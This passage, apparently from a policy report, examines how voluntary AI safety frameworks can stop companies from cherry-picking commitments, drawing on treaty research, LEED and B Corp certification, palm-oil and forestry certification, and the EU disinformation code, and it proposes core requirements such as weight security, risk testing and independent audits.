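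Another omission is that participation now may build support for stronger rules later. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models countries that contribute to a shared good such as limiting climate change. In the model, countries do better under broad, shallow, short-term agreements than under narrow, deep, longer-term ones, and membership can grow from a small start. An organiser who relied on this result should probably give the framework an expiry date, so that companies have to negotiate again. Without one, a shallow framework could stay shallow, and legislators might treat the matter as settled.

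### Why high compliance can be a bad sign

Under the menu that awards 3 credits per module, both companies keep every promise they make but leave out the most valuable module. An organiser could report 100% compliance even though the framework had achieved a third of what it could have.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument about treaties. Other scholars had observed that countries usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs and colleagues reply that countries tend to choose treaties that require only modest changes. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

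A treaty's depth is a measure of how demanding it is, judged by how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is similar to additionality, which describes what a company does rather than what the text requires.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more in the short run by cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the pattern suggests that a framework which works well without penalties may stop working when its commitments become more demanding.

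The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is mixed. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%, so complying required little restraint. They acknowledge that later treaties made deep cuts without strong enforcement, but point out that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, which makes it hard to know how much the treaties themselves required countries to change.

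One of their cases weakens the argument that packages protect the hard parts. Mediterranean countries agreed on a plan to protect the sea by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then got worse. A package stops a company from dropping a module when it signs, but not from weakening that module during negotiations, so the organiser has to pay particular attention to who writes the package.

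### Whether more members means weaker commitments

Downs and colleagues suspected that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, but they left open whether organisers have to choose between depth and participation. In a later model, they had countries vote on a single policy. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains this with 11 countries ranked by their willingness to cut pollution, from most to least. If all 11 join and a simple majority decides, they adopt the policy that the sixth country prefers. If only the five most willing join, they adopt the third country's stricter policy.

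Gilligan argues that the conflict arises because every member has to adopt the same policy. In his own model, countries negotiate a different limit for each member. In his example, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the heaviest polluter |
|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
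| Each of three other countries | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Heaviest polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Total pollution is more than a third lower when the treaty includes the reluctant country than when it leaves it out. That country makes a smaller percentage cut than the others, but they benefit from its cut and will accept stricter limits in return. Letting the others pollute more would not make the treaty more attractive to the reluctant country, so there is no reason to weaken their limits to get it to join.

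Gilligan's model is a limited guide for an AI organiser because it assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts it. The heaviest polluter would be better off outside a treaty among the other four, because it would benefit from their cuts without making any. It joins only because refusing would delay the whole agreement. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties rarely require every relevant country to ratify. The White House Accord did not depend on Microsoft or Amazon signing it either.

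Companies also can't commit to different levels when the point of an agreement is to have one common policy, as with a shared currency. A standard format for reporting AI incidents is similar, since it loses much of its value if each company uses its own format. The security of model weights can more easily vary from company to company.

Gilligan's approach suggests that, instead of choosing modules from a menu, every company could sign every module, with some accepting a lower level. Suppose the framework in the credit model adds a lighter version of weight security that costs A 2 and B 5 and has a safety value of 4. If the lighter version earns 5 credits, B will sign it, and the value from B will rise from 5 to 9. But if the full version also earns 5, A will switch to the lighter one, because it gains 3 credits after costs instead of 1. The value from A would then fall from 15 to 9. To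 keep A on the full version, that version would have to earn more than 7 credits.

In Gilligan's model, countries know one another's preferences, so they can set each limit accurately. An AI organiser usually does not know what a safeguard costs each company. It would be safer to assign levels according to something outsiders can check, such as the capabilities of a company's models, than to let companies choose their own.

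### What environmental treaties show about participation

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members, using 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006 and allowed for the treaty's age and subject. Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30% fewer ratifications. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference. Treaties that offered financial or technical help to all members had 79% more ratifications.

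The finding on targets supports the usual worry that precise commitments put some parties off. The finding on enforcement is less reassuring than it looks, because Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and they accept that many may be little more than nominal. Countries have no reason to avoid a treaty because of a penalty they never expect to face. The sample also excludes problems so difficult that negotiators never produced a treaty.

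The most useful result for an organiser is that assistance which reduces the cost of the hardest module can matter more than the choice between a menu and a package. In the credit model, if shared security tools and expert advice reduced B's cost of weight security from 12 to 5, the whole package would cost B 9, and both companies would sign it for 9 credits. Both would also sign every module on the menu that pays 1, 3 and 5 credits.

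The value of a menu may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that depth conflicts with participation when a group of countries makes its first trade agreement but not in follow-up agreements, because large groups have more varied preferences at the start. If the same is true of AI companies, a menu would be more useful for a first framework than for its successor.

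### How effort moves to what outsiders can measure

The credit model assumes that companies do what they sign. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why companies might concentrate on some parts and neglect others. Its theory concerns an employer who pays somebody to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. For example, critics of paying teachers by test results fear that teachers will spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

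The danger depends on whether the tasks compete for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward when one task is measurable and the other is not. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it simplifies to:

best reward per unit of measured work = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose B₁ is 4 and B₂ is 10. If the two kinds of work do not compete, d is zero and the best reward is 4. If d is 0.3, the best reward falls to 1. If d is 0.4, the best reward is zero, and any reward for measured work would do more harm than good. If doing one kind of work makes the other easier, d is negative and the best reward is higher than 4.

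In an AI framework, documentation is easy for outsiders to see, while weight security is hard to see. If the same engineers are responsible for both, giving companies credit for documentation could lead those engineers to spend less time on security. But if a company has to run new tests to complete its documentation, the credit could improve its testing as well. An organiser can find out which is more likely by asking companies who does the work and what those people would otherwise be doing.

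Under this theory, the menu that awards 1, 3 and 5 credits has a weakness. If outsiders cannot tell whether a company has secured its weights, B can sign the weight-security module, collect 5 credits and do very little. A package is open to the same abuse. B could sign it for 9 credits, spend 4 on documentation and evaluations, ignore weight security and keep the other 5. Members of the UN Global Compact behaved somewhat like this, improving only on superficial measures.

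Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider what an employer can do when better measurement, the obvious remedy, is unavailable. The employer can reduce the reward for the measured task, restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured one, or give the two kinds of task to different people. Similarly, a framework could give companies less public credit for documentation, or require them to have a security team with its own budget and no responsibility for publications.

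### When to choose a menu and when to choose a package

The choice between a package and a menu depends first on how companies will receive credit for signing. If the public is likely to treat every signatory alike, a package is safer, because a menu would give a company that signed only the least demanding module as much credit as one that signed them all. A menu becomes more attractive when the organiser can attach a separate benefit to each module. A regulator can do this by simplifying paperwork for the modules a company has signed, and a large customer can do it by requiring particular modules in its contracts.

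The choice between a package and a menu also depends on the cost of the hardest module. A package works well when most of the important companies can afford that module and the other modules depend on it. A menu is better when the cost varies widely between companies, each module is useful by itself, and no help is available for the companies with the highest costs. If two developers have the only models capable of causing a particular kind of harm, their willingness to sign matters more than that of 20 companies without such models.

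An organiser also has to consider who controls the text. A package is a poor choice if its signatories can weaken it until everyone is comfortable, because they will get full credit for committing to very little. A menu with one demanding module that only a few companies sign may then be better, because it is at least clear what the others have declined. A package is more promising when independent experts or a regulator write the text, or when each company will accept a demanding commitment only if its rivals do the same.

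When these conditions favour requiring some modules but not others, an organiser can make those modules compulsory and leave the rest optional.

Before deciding, an organiser could ask each company which modules it would refuse and what they would cost. Companies have a reason to exaggerate, especially if they want an expensive module made optional. The organiser could make exaggeration harder by asking for staffing plans and suppliers' quotes, and could compare the answers with the costs of companies that already do the work to help identify genuine objections.

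## Choosing the requirements that no company may skip

A short list of mandatory requirements, combined with optional modules, can limit cherry-picking without every company having to accept every module. This works only if the mandatory list includes the requirements that companies would otherwise skip.

An organiser can find those parts by estimating how much harm each one prevents and how much it costs a company. Rough grades such as high, medium and low are enough. Parts that prevent a lot of harm at a high cost are the main candidates for the core, because companies have the strongest reason to avoid them. Cheap and useful parts can go in too, though most companies would probably carry them out anyway. Expensive parts that prevent little harm are best left out of the framework altogether, since they give companies a good reason to refuse the rest.

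Some parts of a commitment also depend on others. A promise to hold back a model that fails a safety test means little if the test is optional, so an organiser who makes the promise compulsory must make the test compulsory too. The organiser should therefore consider the combined burden of both requirements.

### A worked example with ten criteria

In a points scheme, a company earns points for each criterion it meets and passes if it reaches a certain total. Suppose a scheme has ten criteria that cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each earns one point, and the pass mark is six. The cheapest way to pass is to meet the six easiest criteria, which costs 21 and omits the four hardest. The organiser could change the rules in several ways:

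| Rule | Cheapest pass | Cost | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six points | 1 to 6 | 21 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Any seven points | 1 to 7 | 28 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Six points, including criteria 9 and 10 | 1 to 4, 9, 10 | 29 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Any eight points | 1 to 8 | 36 | 9, 10 |
| Criteria 9 and 10, plus six points from the rest | 1 to 6, 9, 10 | 40 | 7, 8 |

Making the two hardest criteria compulsory raises the effort needed to pass from 21 to 29. With a pass mark of seven instead, companies need almost as much effort but can still skip the three hardest criteria. Even with a pass mark of nine, a company could skip the hardest criterion.

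Under the 29-point rule, the compulsory criteria displace criteria 5 and 6, which companies used to meet but no longer need. The last rule in the table prevents this by giving no points for the compulsory criteria, but a company willing to spend only 35 would then refuse to join.

The example also assumes that the most expensive criteria are the most useful. If criterion 10 were a pointless reporting exercise, making it compulsory would waste money and drive companies away.

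### Which points builders choose under LEED

The US Green Building Council certifies buildings under a scheme called LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), which uses a rule like the last one in the table. Under version 4, every new building must meet 13 prerequisites, which earn no points. Its owner then picks from a list of optional credits worth up to 110 points. A building needs 40 points for basic certification, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum.

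Builders choose some credits far more often than others. *LEED v4 Adoption Patterns and Regional Variations Across US-Based Projects* (2025) examines the scorecards of 1,252 new buildings. Of these, 99% earned the credit for having a LEED-accredited professional on the project and 95% earned the credit for managing indoor air quality during construction. Only 13% earned the daylight credit, 8% the acoustics credit and 6% the credit for demand response, which rewards buildings that can cut their electricity use when the grid is under strain. Builders collected about 80% of the points for innovation, some of which need little more than a standard template, but 41% of the points for materials. According to *A decade review of the credits obtained by LEED v2.2* (2016), innovation points were also the easiest to obtain under an earlier version of LEED, while energy and materials points were the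 hardest.

Builders may miss a credit because of a building's location rather than by choice. About a third of the buildings earned the credit for access to good public transport, and the share varied widely by region. An owner in a town without trains cannot earn that credit at any reasonable price. Making every rarely earned credit compulsory would exclude buildings in such towns without improving them.

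Free choice among points can also defeat the purpose of certifying. The US government adopted LEED for federal buildings largely to save energy. Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021), in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, compared retrofitted federal buildings that had the certificate with similar ones that did not. They estimated that certification cut energy use by 3%, with a plausible range from a 12% cut to a 6% increase. An energy score one standard deviation higher did go with 12.6% lower energy use. But higher water scores went with worse energy efficiency, which Clay and colleagues attribute partly to managers dividing fixed budgets between the two. Uncertified federal buildings were improving too, so this trade-off probably explains only some of the missing savings.

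### Scores just above the threshold

Builders pay close attention to pass marks. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) studied 5,238 buildings certified under earlier versions of LEED, when Gold required 39 points. Only 48 buildings scored 38, while 523 scored 39. The number of buildings also jumped at the Silver and Platinum thresholds, but not at 43, a score with no special significance.

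Matisoff and colleagues see this as good news. They estimate that 15–20% of the buildings scored higher than they would have without the thresholds, because owners who were just short of a level earned another point or two. But owners who would have gone further may have stopped once they reached Gold. Only 192 buildings scored 43 points, in the middle of the Gold range, compared with about 369 in a smooth distribution. The second figure depends on how the researchers smoothed the data, so the gap is only weak evidence that some owners stopped early.

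The lowest level may work differently. In *Influence of Minimum Project Requirements on Sustainable Design Outcomes* (2021), the architect Daniel Overbey reports that, among 30,000 more recent scores, the most common Gold score was exactly the minimum. The most common score for basic certification was 48, two points short of Silver. He suggests that some of those teams had aimed for Silver and settled for basic certification.

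The Green Building Council has since taken away some of the choice. Version 5 has 16 prerequisites, including detailed metering of major energy systems, which used to be part of an optional credit. Under the draft described in Malin and Melton's *LEED v5* (2024), 80 points were no longer enough for Platinum, the top level. A new building also had to be highly efficient and all-electric, include renewable energy and reduce the emissions from its construction materials. The credit text in LEEDuser's *NC-v5 EAc1* makes all five electrification points compulsory for Platinum and optional below it. An organiser who fears that a long list of compulsory requirements will put companies off can likewise set a few for everyone and more for those that want the highest rating.

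Some of the new prerequisites require less than their names suggest. Buildings' *Best Practices for Navigating the New LEED v5 Reality* lists assessments of climate resilience, social impact and occupants' needs. An owner could complete all three without changing much about the building. Compulsory assessments are useful when nobody knows how large a risk is, but they don't guarantee that anyone will reduce it.

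There is also a case against adding many more mandatory requirements. *LEED v4 Adoption Patterns* recommends additional prerequisites to discourage point-chasing, but warns that too many would make LEED rigid and harder to adapt to different places. As an alternative, it proposes requiring at least 60% of the points in every category for the higher levels. That would stop builders from neglecting a whole category, but they could still avoid the hardest credit in it.

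### Why B Corp abolished its score

B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies companies as B Corps for their social and environmental performance, went further than LEED. Until recently, a company needed 80 out of 200 points across five areas. The law firm Linklaters notes that no area had a minimum. The BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing* explains that a company could be weak in one area and make up for it in others.

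In April 2025 B Lab replaced the score with minimum requirements on seven topics, including climate action, human rights and fair work. The change followed four years of consultation and more than 26,000 pieces of feedback, according to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification* (2025). B Lab's *Evolving the Standards for B Corp Certification* says that the flexible score was very valuable in its first 15 years but had also shown its limitations. B Lab's *The new B Corp Standards are here, and they mean (better) business* gives the further reason that minimum requirements make it clearer what being a B Corp means.

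B Lab was also under pressure from its own members. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that more than 30 B Corps and business groups had signed an open letter opposing the certification of Nespresso, the coffee company. The signatories accused B Lab of letting multinationals "do the bare minimum". Nespresso told the BBC that it had been "rigorously" assessed. Both claims could be true, since a company can be assessed rigorously against a standard that is too low.

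The new standards have drawn objections of their own:

- **They cost more to meet.** B Lab's *What you need to know about evolving the standards for B Corp* records concerns during the consultation about extra documents, staff time and outside help, which some companies might not be able to afford.
- **They still omit something important.** The soap maker Dr. Bronner’s (2025) welcomed clearer definitions of several terms that companies had previously been able to interpret for themselves. But it objected that B Lab does not require multinationals to get independent certification of the farms that supply them.
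- **They give less reward for doing more than the minimum.** B Lab's *Key Changes to the New Standards* confirms that B Lab considered an "exceeds" category and left it out, though it is looking for other ways to recognise strong performance.

The objection from Dr. Bronner's shows a weakness in any list of minimum requirements. Once every company has to meet the list, people argue instead about what belongs on it, and companies can avoid a costly requirement that is left off as easily as they could under the points scheme.

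B Lab sets more requirements, and harder ones, for larger companies. Linklaters also describes an "equity mechanism" that lets some companies opt out of 10–15% of the detailed sub-requirements. This allows some cherry-picking, and its effect depends on which sub-requirements those companies drop.

It is too early to say whether the change has improved companies' conduct or deterred many of them. The first nine companies were certified under the new standards in June 2026 (BusinessGreen, *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards*, 2026). In September, *New chapter for B Corp* (Sillitoe, 2026) reported that 20 businesses had become the first in the UK to be certified under them. B Lab had more than 9,600 certified companies under the old standards, but they are moving to the new standards gradually, so the small numbers do not show that the rest have given up.

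### Rules against certifying only the good sites

A company with many sites can cherry-pick in another way, by meeting every requirement at its best sites and none at the others. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) faces this problem because it certifies individual mills and the plantations that supply them. Without further rules, a grower could get a few model estates certified and keep clearing forest elsewhere.

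The RSPO's rules on partial certification therefore also cover the uncertified sites. A grower must have a timetable for certifying all of them and must not have cleared primary forest or areas of high conservation value there since November 2005. It also needs a process for resolving land and labour disputes and must deal with any breaches of the law. These conditions are less demanding than full certification, but they rule out the worst practices from the start.

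The rules can have force. In 2016 the RSPO suspended the certification of the whole IOI Group, a large Malaysian grower, after a complaint about forest and peatland clearance by its subsidiaries in Indonesian Borneo. Unilever and other large customers stopped buying from IOI. The RSPO lifted the suspension about four months later, after IOI submitted a plan to fix the problems. The threat of suspension works less well on a company that can manage without the certificate. Indofood's plantation business left the RSPO in 2019 after a ruling against it over labour abuses.

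The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood and paper, applies a similar idea to whole corporate groups. Under its Policy for Association, it can end its association with a group involved in illegal logging, human rights violations or large-scale forest clearance, even if the group's certified operations are faultless. It did this to the timber company Danzer in 2013 because of a subsidiary's role in violence against villagers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It readmitted Danzer the following year, after the company took steps to make amends.

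Other cases have taken much longer. A campaign group complained in 2017 that Korindo, an Indonesian conglomerate, had cleared forest for palm oil, and the FSC did not end its relationship with the company until 2021. The enforcement cases against IOI, Danzer and Korindo all began with outside organisations investigating remote sites themselves, so a company has much less to fear from such rules if nobody visits its other sites.

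An AI developer could apply every safeguard to its public chatbot but few to a more capable model that only its own staff use, or to one released by a subsidiary. Such a model would be the equivalent of an uncertified plantation. A core requirement should therefore cover every model in the corporate group above a stated level of capability. If that is too much at first, the organiser can follow the RSPO's approach and set a few immediate conditions for all those models, with a timetable for the rest.

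### Two treaties, with and without a choice

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, is close to a pure package because Article 309 bars reservations unless another article expressly allows them. In the negotiations, coastal states gained rights over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, for example, while naval powers secured passage through straits. Reservations could have let either side undo this bargain by keeping its gains and opting out of its concessions.

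About 170 parties have joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so its ban on reservations did not keep most states out. The ban did lead states to press their objections by renegotiating the text instead of filing reservations. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the rules on mining the deep seabed and could not join without accepting them. Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994, and most industrial countries then joined, though the United States has not.

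Article 298 of the Convention does, however, let states exclude certain disputes from binding settlement, including those about sea boundaries and military activities. China did so in 2006. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, China refused to take part and rejected the ruling in 2016, even though the tribunal had found that most of the claims fell outside the exclusions. In an AI framework, the equivalent mistake would be to make every safety module compulsory but let companies decline the outside audit.

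The revised European Social Charter of 1996, a treaty on social and economic rights, gives states much more choice. Each state must accept at least six of nine core articles, such as those on the right to work, collective bargaining and social security. In total, it must accept at least 16 of the Charter's 31 articles or 63 of its 98 numbered paragraphs.

This guarantees breadth but does not protect any particular right, because a state can leave out any three of the nine core articles. Bulgaria and Hungary both left out the article on migrant workers. Many migrants cannot vote where they work, which may make their article politically easy to omit. Outside the core list, many states declined the right to housing. Ireland accepted nearly everything else, but objected that the housing article was worded too generally and said it would wait to see how the Council of Europe interpreted it.

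France and Portugal accepted the whole Charter, so not every state stopped at the minimum. Every five years, the Council of Europe also reviews with each state whether it could accept the provisions it left out.

An AI framework that asked for "any six of nine" safety measures would have the Charter's weakness, since each company could drop the three it found hardest. If the organiser considers a measure essential, it has to name that measure as mandatory. Ireland's objection is also a reason to define the measure precisely, because a careful company may refuse a vague obligation that a careless one would sign.

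### Candidate core requirements for AI

Five requirements seem to be the best candidates for developers of the most capable models. They are based on the criteria above, and no existing framework has tested them as a set.

| Requirement | Reason to make it compulsory |
|---|---|
| Protect model weights against theft | Other safeguards fail if a thief can run the model without them |
| Test for a fixed list of severe risks before release and before wide internal use | Decisions about safeguards depend on the results, and embarrassing results are a reason not to look |
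| Set conditions for halting development or release, and name who can enforce them | Tests have no effect if nobody has to act on them |
| Report serious incidents to an outside body within a set time | A company has a reason to stay silent, and others cannot learn from what they don't know about |
| Let an independent assessor check the other four | A company could otherwise sign everything and neglect what outsiders cannot see |

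Companies score low on weight security and on testing for every listed risk, and some frontier safety frameworks have no conditions for halting development. This suggests that companies would neglect some of these requirements if they had the choice.

The case for outside assessment also draws on evidence from other industries. ISO 14001, which has audits, produced better results in some respects than Responsible Care did when it had no audits.

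Other commitments can stay optional. Labelling AI-generated images applies only to companies whose models make them, and those companies were already doing well on it. Public education and research on social problems are worthwhile, but no other safeguard depends on them. Reporting what a model can do takes little enough effort to be compulsory, but requiring it would change little because all 16 White House signatories already did it.

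The strongest objection is that five expensive requirements may be too many for a framework that offers companies little in return. An organiser who could secure only two should probably choose testing and outside assessment. These would at least show how dangerous a model is, so that customers and governments could press for the other three. The case for choosing weight security would be stronger if the models were already known to be dangerous if stolen.

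### When the science is unsettled and companies differ

Precise requirements are hard to write when researchers disagree about how to measure the risk. A framework that required a particular test for biological weapons risk might be out of date within a year, and companies could meanwhile train their models to do well on that test. But requiring only "appropriate testing" would let each company decide what was appropriate.

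One solution is to keep the question constant and let the testing methods change. The core could require every company to find out whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, to have outsiders try to prove the company wrong, and to treat an unclear result as a yes until further tests settle it. Without the last condition, a company would benefit from doing poor tests. Independent experts could keep the list of acceptable methods in an annex and update it every six months, without asking companies to sign again. If the signatories controlled the annex, they could weaken the requirement without changing the main text.

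New requirements can also start as optional ones. LEED tests ideas as pilot credits before adding some to its main system, and it moved its energy metering rule from the optional list to the prerequisites. The organiser of an AI commitment could announce in advance the conditions for making a module compulsory, such as three companies having carried it out for a year and an assessor having found that it works. Companies that oppose the module would then have a reason not to try it, so the organiser should also accept evidence from governments and independent laboratories.

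Companies that differ more often need different duties than exemptions. For example, a developer that plans to publish its model's weights has no reason to guard them forever, but it cannot undo publication, and users can remove the safeguards. Its equivalent duty could be to protect the weights until testing is complete and to test the model with its safeguards removed. This may be harder to meet than the ordinary weight-security requirement, and some open developers would object that it discriminates against them. The organiser can answer that the rule is based on what people can do with the model.

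The organiser still has to decide which companies the core requirements cover. Capability is the fairest basis, but a company that tests its models badly could conclude that none of them qualifies. A cruder measure, such as the computing power used in training, is harder to manipulate and can serve as a first filter. Any model above a set threshold would be covered unless an independent assessor agreed that it was not dangerous. Some small but capable models would fall below the threshold, so the assessor should also be able to add a model when there is evidence that the requirements should apply to it.

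## Making refusal and non-compliance costly

A mandatory requirement changes little if a company faces no consequences for ignoring it. An organiser can penalise companies that refuse a commitment, or that sign it and do nothing. The penalties range from publishing a list of gaps to fining the company, but companies have found ways around all of them.

The European Union's code on disinformation illustrates several of these tools. It began as a set of voluntary commitments that companies could choose from, and regulators later tied it to a binding law. The companies' choices before and after that change are on public record.

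### Publishing adherence part by part

The mildest tool is a public record of which modules each company has accepted. Keeping this record requires no power over the companies, and it makes it harder for a company that accepted a quarter of a framework to take credit for all of it.

Companies signed a first version of the disinformation code in 2018 and a stronger one in 2022. The 2022 version has 44 commitments, most of them divided into measures, 128 in all. They cover subjects such as political advertising, fake accounts and cooperation with fact-checkers. According to the European Commission, each signatory lists the measures it accepts in a document that anyone can read online. The large platforms report every six months on what they have done under each measure.

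Companies can weaken this tool by filing incomplete reports. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, scored the 859 pages of reports that platforms published in early 2023, the first under the stronger code. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok failed to describe their work fully for 49% of the measures that required a description, and left out data for 58% of those that required figures. Asked how Instagram helped its users think critically about information, Meta described a campaign on privacy settings and screen time. Twitter (now X) got the lowest possible score and left the code in May 2023. The scores measure the quality of reporting, so a platform with a low score could still have done good work.

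### How platforms cut their commitments by 31%

A stated aim of the 2022 code was to come under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Once the European Commission has recognised a code under the DSA, it can use the code as a benchmark for judging whether a signatory has done enough. Outside auditors also check every year whether the signatory keeps its commitments. According to the Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the code was recognised on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July.

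Three weeks before that decision, the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares them with the 2022 versions. The organisation, itself a signatory of the code, counted how many of 132 measures each of 11 services had accepted. That total includes four commitments that have no separate measures, each counted as one measure. The average number accepted per service fell by 31%, from 76.8 in 2022 to 52.8 in 2025.

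The cut was uneven. Adding up the figures for each company's services gives these totals:

| Company | Services counted | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
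| Total | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

Microsoft alone accounts for 46% of the dropped subscriptions.

Platforms cut their commitments on disinformation itself by more than the overall 31%. About 32 of the 77 measures that the average service accepted in 2022 were about administering the code, such as maintaining its website and attending its taskforce, and platforms kept most of those. Excluding them, the average service went from 44.5 measures to 24.8, a cut of 44%. The deepest cuts were to measures on fact-checking (64%), political advertising (55%) and support for researchers (52%). All four companies dropped a promise to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers who want platform data.

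A company that drops its subscription to a measure may still be doing some of the work. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a review by a network of European fact-checkers, reports that LinkedIn gave up every fact-checking measure but still used one fact-checking partner to cover all of Europe. Companies may also have dropped some commitments that they were not meeting anyway. Research and fact-checking scored lowest in Mündges and Park's study, and EFCSN concludes that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before abandoning them. Dropping such a commitment makes the public record more accurate, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to it.

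### Comply or explain

Under the disinformation code's version of comply or explain, signatories can explain why a measure is not relevant to their services (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The DSA adds some pressure, because the Commission may take an unexplained refusal into account when judging whether a platform has met its legal duties.

The explanations in the January 2025 documents varied in quality. LinkedIn argued that the fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risk profile. Democracy Reporting International compared this with LinkedIn's own 2024 risk assessment, which rated election misinformation as likely, critical in severity and high risk overall. LinkedIn's explanation looks weak, but outsiders could test it only because the company had given one.

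Google called the measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube. It said it gave users other tools for judging accuracy, but did not name them in the document, so nobody could compare them with the measures it had dropped.

Google, Microsoft and TikTok ban political advertisements, so they dropped the measures on political advertising. This is partly reasonable, since a platform without such advertisements has none to label. But a ban works only if the platform can recognise a political advertisement, and some of the dropped measures were meant to produce a common definition. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by social media platforms to enforce their advertising rules during Hungary's April 2026 election.

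Britain has the longest experience with "comply or explain". Since the 1990s, companies listed on the London Stock Exchange have had to follow a corporate governance code or explain their departures from it. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations and tended to repeat them from year to year.

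Good explanations were informative, though. In a related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with valid reasons for departing from the code performed better than companies that complied fully. This suggests that forcing every company to comply could have done some harm. It does not prove that departing from the code helped these companies, because well-run companies may simply write better explanations.

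Later reviews by the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator responsible for the British code, found some of the same problems. In guidance from 2021, it criticised companies for explaining departures from the code in too little detail or not disclosing them. It asked companies to give the background, a convincing reason, the risks and how they reduce them, and a date by which they expect to comply. In its next two annual samples, fewer companies claimed full compliance. The drop is at least as likely to reflect greater candour as worse governance.

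British shareholders can vote against directors whose explanations do not satisfy them. Nobody has that role in most AI frameworks, so an organiser who adopts comply or explain should appoint a reviewer and publish the reviewer's answer next to each explanation. The reviewer could start by comparing the explanation with what the company tells regulators and investors about the same risk, which is the check that exposed LinkedIn's weak reasoning.

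### Whether the law or politics caused the cuts

The first argument for blaming the law is that the companies rewrote their commitments because the code was about to gain legal weight. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping measures on media literacy and safe design, arguing that such terms were too vague to audit. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is more specific than the DSA and therefore easier to audit. That may be true, but companies are also more likely to break a specific commitment than a vague one.

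The other possible explanation is politics. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. LinkedIn (2025) dated its new subscription document 15 January, and Google's refusal to adopt fact-checking became public on 16 January. Donald Trump took office on 20 January. AllSides' *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube* (2025) reports that technology executives were courting Trump at the time, and that Zuckerberg and Apple's Tim Cook urged him to resist EU enforcement.

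According to the European Commission, a second EU code, on illegal hate speech, gained the same legal status on 20 January 2025 at its signatories' request. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* calls the contrast with the disinformation code paradoxical. Even X signed the hate speech code. Neither audits nor the political mood, then, kept the companies out of every European code. But the hate speech code covers content that is already illegal, so signing it added less to the companies' obligations. Most disinformation is lawful, and fact-checking it was a particular target of Trump's supporters.

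Differences between the companies are also evidence against politics as the main cause. Meta had attacked fact-checking most publicly, yet it made the smallest cuts and kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures in Europe, though it warned that it might reconsider. Google had taken its position before the change of president. Axios' *Google won't add fact checks despite new EU law* (2025) reports that fact-checking had never been part of how Google moderates content and that the company had already told EU lawmakers privately that it would not change this.

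The legal explanation doesn't fit Google well either. In its response to its 2025 audit, Google lists the services that the DSA's strictest rules cover, including Search and YouTube. Google Advertising is not on the list, yet Google dropped 39% of that service's measures, compared with 25% for YouTube and 21% for Search. A different law explains much of this. In November 2024, Google announced that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU because of new rules on labelling and targeting them.

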